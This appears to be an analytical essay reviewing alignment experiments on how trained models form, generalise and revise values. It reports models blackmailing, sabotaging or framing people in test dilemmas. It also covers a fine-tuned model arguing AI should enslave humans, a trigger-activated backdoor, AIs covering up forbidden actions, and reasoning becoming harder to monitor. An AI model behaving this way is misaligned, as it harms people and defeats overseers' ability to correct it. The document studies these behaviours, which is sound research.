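Turner used experiments to investigate whether a real network has several goals that depend on the situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. Turner supervised the work and later cited it as evidence for situational shards.

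### Two goals in one maze network

The network has about 3.5 million parameters and chooses each step based on a picture of the maze. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area at the top right. Each time the network earned a reward, it had both reached the cheese and gone to the top right, so training could have strengthened either habit.

The researchers then studied how the network behaved when the cheese was elsewhere. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The same network sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, the researchers could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances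 eliminated nearly two-fifths of the errors.

The network's behavior depended on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the network were weighing the value of cheese against the effort of reaching it, its behavior should depend only on the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. The network behaved more like the woman who eats Oreos when they are in view.

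Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through it are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. Numbers from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11 per cent. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often sent it to a spot the researchers chose.

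Chan had suggested testing for shards by weakening one goal and leaving another intact. The maze experiment came close to this. The researchers recorded the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it while the network was running, which made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar adjustment for the corner increased corner-seeking, and the two adjustments could be combined without interfering with each other.

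However, adding the cheese adjustment did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner adjustment did not reduce corner-seeking. Subtracting the cheese adjustment often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Hiding the cheese doesn't change the network's tendency to seek it, so the channels may have more to do with locating cheese than with the strength of that tendency.

This is fairly strong evidence for shard theory's starting point, that a single reward can produce several goals, each active in some situations. The behavioural findings mostly held in more than a dozen similar networks. But the network only took in a picture and output a move. It had no way to examine or change its goals, so the experiment can't support one account of what reflection does over another.

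### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined language models' choices across many scenarios to see whether their stated preferences fitted one consistent utility function. A model that chose at random would often be inconsistent. For any three outcomes, its choices between each pair would form one of eight equally likely patterns, two of which are circular, so about a quarter of its sets of three would fit no ranking.

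The preferences of more capable models were more coherent. This is some evidence against Pope's view that it would be extremely hard to extract an informative utility function from a learned agent. His example of the brick doesn't apply here, because the function ranks outcomes people can describe and recognise, and it could have failed to fit the models' preferences.

The result fits Turner's view better, since he expects shards to merge into something like a utility function, but it would fit Ngo's equally well. A model has consistent preferences whether it gives fixed weights to honesty, comfort and thrift or gives weight only to guests' satisfaction, so we can't tell from greater coherence which kind of model it is becoming.

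The measurement can also mislead, because a model that must pick one of two options will pick one even if it has no preference, and a consistent habit in how it answers can look like a value. The choices are hypothetical too, so they show only the model's stated preferences.

*Utility Engineering* also compares different models. A more capable model has usually had more training, which may have made its answers consistent before anyone asked it to reflect. The paper is therefore weak evidence that models converge on a utility function and almost no evidence about how a model would do so.

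### When training changes more than it was meant to

Training can change a model's values, sometimes far more broadly than its examples would suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by arguing that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

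The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer implied any ill will. This fits Ngo's idea that training favours simple values, since a general disposition to harm people may be simpler to learn than a habit confined to certain kinds of code.

Another version of the experiment fits shard theory better. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and it also misbehaved in other ways only when the trigger was present. So a single trigger activated a new disposition that affected many kinds of behaviour.

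GPT-4o's earlier training in good behaviour did not prevent the change. This is not evidence against the continuity claim, because the model had no chance to consider the new training and refuse it. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. The old values may have survived, or the model may have quickly relearned them.

The values a model learns from examples can depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specs.

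Suppose two models both learn to recommend the village shop, but one has read that the reason is to support neighbours and the other that short journeys save fuel. If the shop starts selling strawberries flown in from abroad, the first model will still recommend buying them there, but the second will not. Li and colleagues' result supports shard theory's claim that early learning shapes the effect of later training. It also shows that an observer can conclude little about a model's values from the examples used to train it.

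### Teaching reasons instead of cases

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models would generalise better if the models learned the reasons for it. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22 per cent of the time.

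The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training the model on the answers. The assistant still did the right thing in every new example, but it more often explained why.

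| Training examples | Millions of tokens | Misaligned behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because its training examples were least like the test. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting round the rules. This small set worked about as well as one 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did best overall on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour.

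The subject of the conversations did little by itself to reduce misaligned behaviour. A Claude model drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, which gives some support to the idea that early values persist. But that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same values. A harder test would reward the model for something that conflicted with its values, such as making money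 for a dishonest client.

These results support broad values over narrow reflexes, but they don't favour either account of reflection. A shard theorist can say that the reasons attached the value to a general concept that is present in many situations, such as betraying someone's trust. Ngo can say that the reasons helped training find a simpler value behind many cases. On both accounts, Claude did not arrive at the value through its own reflection. Other copies of Claude wrote the reasons, guided by people's instructions, and training then changed the weights. The researchers turned off the models' extended thinking in these examples.

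Some learned values also remained tied to a particular character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked "what do you think" instead of asking what Claude believed. If a model's honesty is part of being Claude, it may be less active when the model thinks of itself as something else. Turner worried about this kind of change in self-understanding in the case of the robot on a server farm.

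Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cases in which Claude and other AIs attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

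The two accounts are compatible. Training directly on the dilemmas also generalised poorly in the earlier experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The successes came from a few carefully made sets of examples, mostly in tests on older models, while Lindsey describes what alignment training often does.

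Poor generalisation is to be expected if values are context-bound, so it supports shard theory's description of trained networks. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on shards to keep an AI good, because such values may be inactive when the AI reflects.

### What deliberation does to moral judgments

In all of these experiments, training made the changes. A second group of experiments leaves the weights alone and lets models think.

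In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do more good overall. In the solo condition, a model working alone rated how acceptable it was to break the rule, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

The groups were more willing to accept the harm, but only in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Their willingness did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

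In the researchers' statistical model, discussing a personal dilemma multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (*e*^0.594, where 0.594 is the model's coefficient). If a solo model had an even chance of rating the push above 4, a model in a group would have about a 64 per cent chance. The effect varied a lot between models. It was largest in Gemma 3, and in GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

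At first sight, this looks like the takeover by a principle that Ngo describes. The groups' judgments shifted in a way that would narrow the gap between how they judge harm done with a lever and harm done by hand, and an aversion to hands-on harm seems to have lost influence during discussion.

But follow-up tests suggest a different explanation. Earlier research had found that human groups become more utilitarian because they give more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that groups of models gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model. A model that had adopted the greatest good as its principle should have given more weight to consequences, so some of these models seem to have partly lost a norm without gaining a principle to replace it.

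Discussion among the copies may also have mattered more than each copy's own thinking. Copies of one model tend to start with similar views, and instructions to agree could lead them to reinforce whatever most of them already leaned towards. Having one model think alone for six rounds would help test this. The weights also didn't change, so a fresh copy of the model would start with the old judgments. The experiment is modest evidence that deliberation can weaken a context-bound value for the length of a conversation, and only weak evidence that a single principle takes over.

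*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* is about reasoning that fails to bring a model's actions into line with its stated values. Reflection may therefore change what a model says without changing what it does.

Models' reasoning is also getting harder to follow from what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who want to know which values influenced a newer model's reflection may have to look at its internal activity.

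### Models that rewrite their own instructions

No published experiment seems to have tested the continuity claim directly, by comparing a model's behaviour before and after it reflects on its trained values. The closest attempts let models revise written instructions they would later follow.

Stroganov started six models with an empty system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In each round, a model could draft new instructions, test them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt or reject them. It could also declare that no further change was worthwhile. In some runs Stroganov assigned no goal, in others asked the model to make itself happier, and in others asked it to make itself better in whatever way it chose. Each model did nine runs, normally of up to 20 rounds.

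A model whose output states that it is finished resembles a reflectively stable agent, at least with respect to its instructions. This happened far more often with some models than with others.

| Model | Runs declared finished (of 9) | Drafts rejected | New instructions better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
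| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The last column comes from a check on the runs in which models tried to improve. Stroganov had each model answer one of its own test questions under its old and new instructions. The same model, still following the old instructions, then chose the better answer without knowing which instructions had produced it. One GPT-4o run went on for 101 rounds without finishing, and the wording changed every round. Yet in 20 comparisons, most from that run, the model never reliably preferred either answer, so this check detected neither improvement nor decline.

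Some of the results support continuity. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting; the sixth, Gemini, was no longer available. Each of the five models' final instructions were closer to its own original answers than to those of any other model. Runs by the same model also ended with modestly more similar values than runs by different models, averaging 0.59 and 0.48 respectively on a scale from 0 (no shared values) to 1 (identical lists).

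However, 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped honesty, helpfulness, safety or the acknowledgement of uncertainty from instructions that had included it. In one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's happiness runs, the instructions shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The model's reasoning was that values produce behaviour by themselves, so instructions for applying them were unnecessary. Helpfulness and uncertainty were also lost from the text during the run.

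This is the closest these experiments come to a model systematizing its values by its own reasoning. But Sonnet tested the eight words in more than 15 situations and found no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version, probably because its weights still contained everything the text left out. If so, shortening the text didn't change its values.

Other models moved away from simplicity. When Grok-4 tried to improve itself, it kept adding worthy causes such as privacy, sustainability and mental health, and in one run the instructions grew from 78 words to 212. In a happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then rejected that identity because a tapestry doesn't grow and became the Gardener. It later gave up the Gardener, describing tending things as a burden, and after several more identities it was the Weaver again. Neither a values handshake nor a ruling principle would return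 a model to an identity it had rejected. Pope's view fits better, since it holds that a person who asks what she values may get a different answer each time.

The values that appeared also depended on the question a model reflected on. Averaged over the models, 99 per cent of their instructions mentioned the user when they tried to improve themselves, but only 31 per cent did when they tried to become happier. This is what one would expect if reflection draws on whichever values the context activates, though the wording of the happiness task may have made users less relevant.

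Stroganov searched the instructions from runs without an assigned goal for certain words related to domination, deception or power-seeking and found none. This is weaker evidence about a drive for power than the tests of what models do when they can take resources, because a model could have such a drive without writing about it. The differences between tasks are also uncertain because each model had only three runs of each kind. Hidden instructions from the companies that run the models may also have affected the results.

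### Revising borrowed values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* measured what agents did as well as what they wrote. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved programs for six tasks, such as packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048. At the start of each session, an agent read a short statement of values based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One statement favoured openness to change and included an instruction to prefer bold transformations to small, safe adjustments. Another favoured conservation, the opposite value in Schwartz's theory.

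The values made a clear difference as long as they stayed fixed. Across all tasks, the chance that a run with openness scored higher than a run with conservation, minus the chance that it scored lower, was 0.58. If there were no ties, the run with openness would score higher about 79 per cent of the time. Irrelevant text of a similar length had almost no effect.

The differences narrowed when the agents could revise their values. Agents that started with the most successful values did worse than before, and those with the least successful did better. In the hotel experiment, if two models with opposite values grew more alike, that would be a sign that something had overridden their original values, and on that reading this result favours the critics.

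But the agents' starting values came from a page of text, while the dispositions that Claude Opus 5 had acquired in training were the same in every agent. When the agents rewrote the page, those trained dispositions may have replaced the values written there. That would be evidence for continuity, since the trained values would have steered the revision.

Alternatively, the tasks themselves may have caused the convergence. Every agent was trying to improve a program, and the revised statements became more specific to the task. Agents that began with opposite values could have ended up with much the same practical advice because it was useful. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to start with models whose weights encode different values, and measure those values as well as the scores, because agents with quite different values can pack circles equally well.
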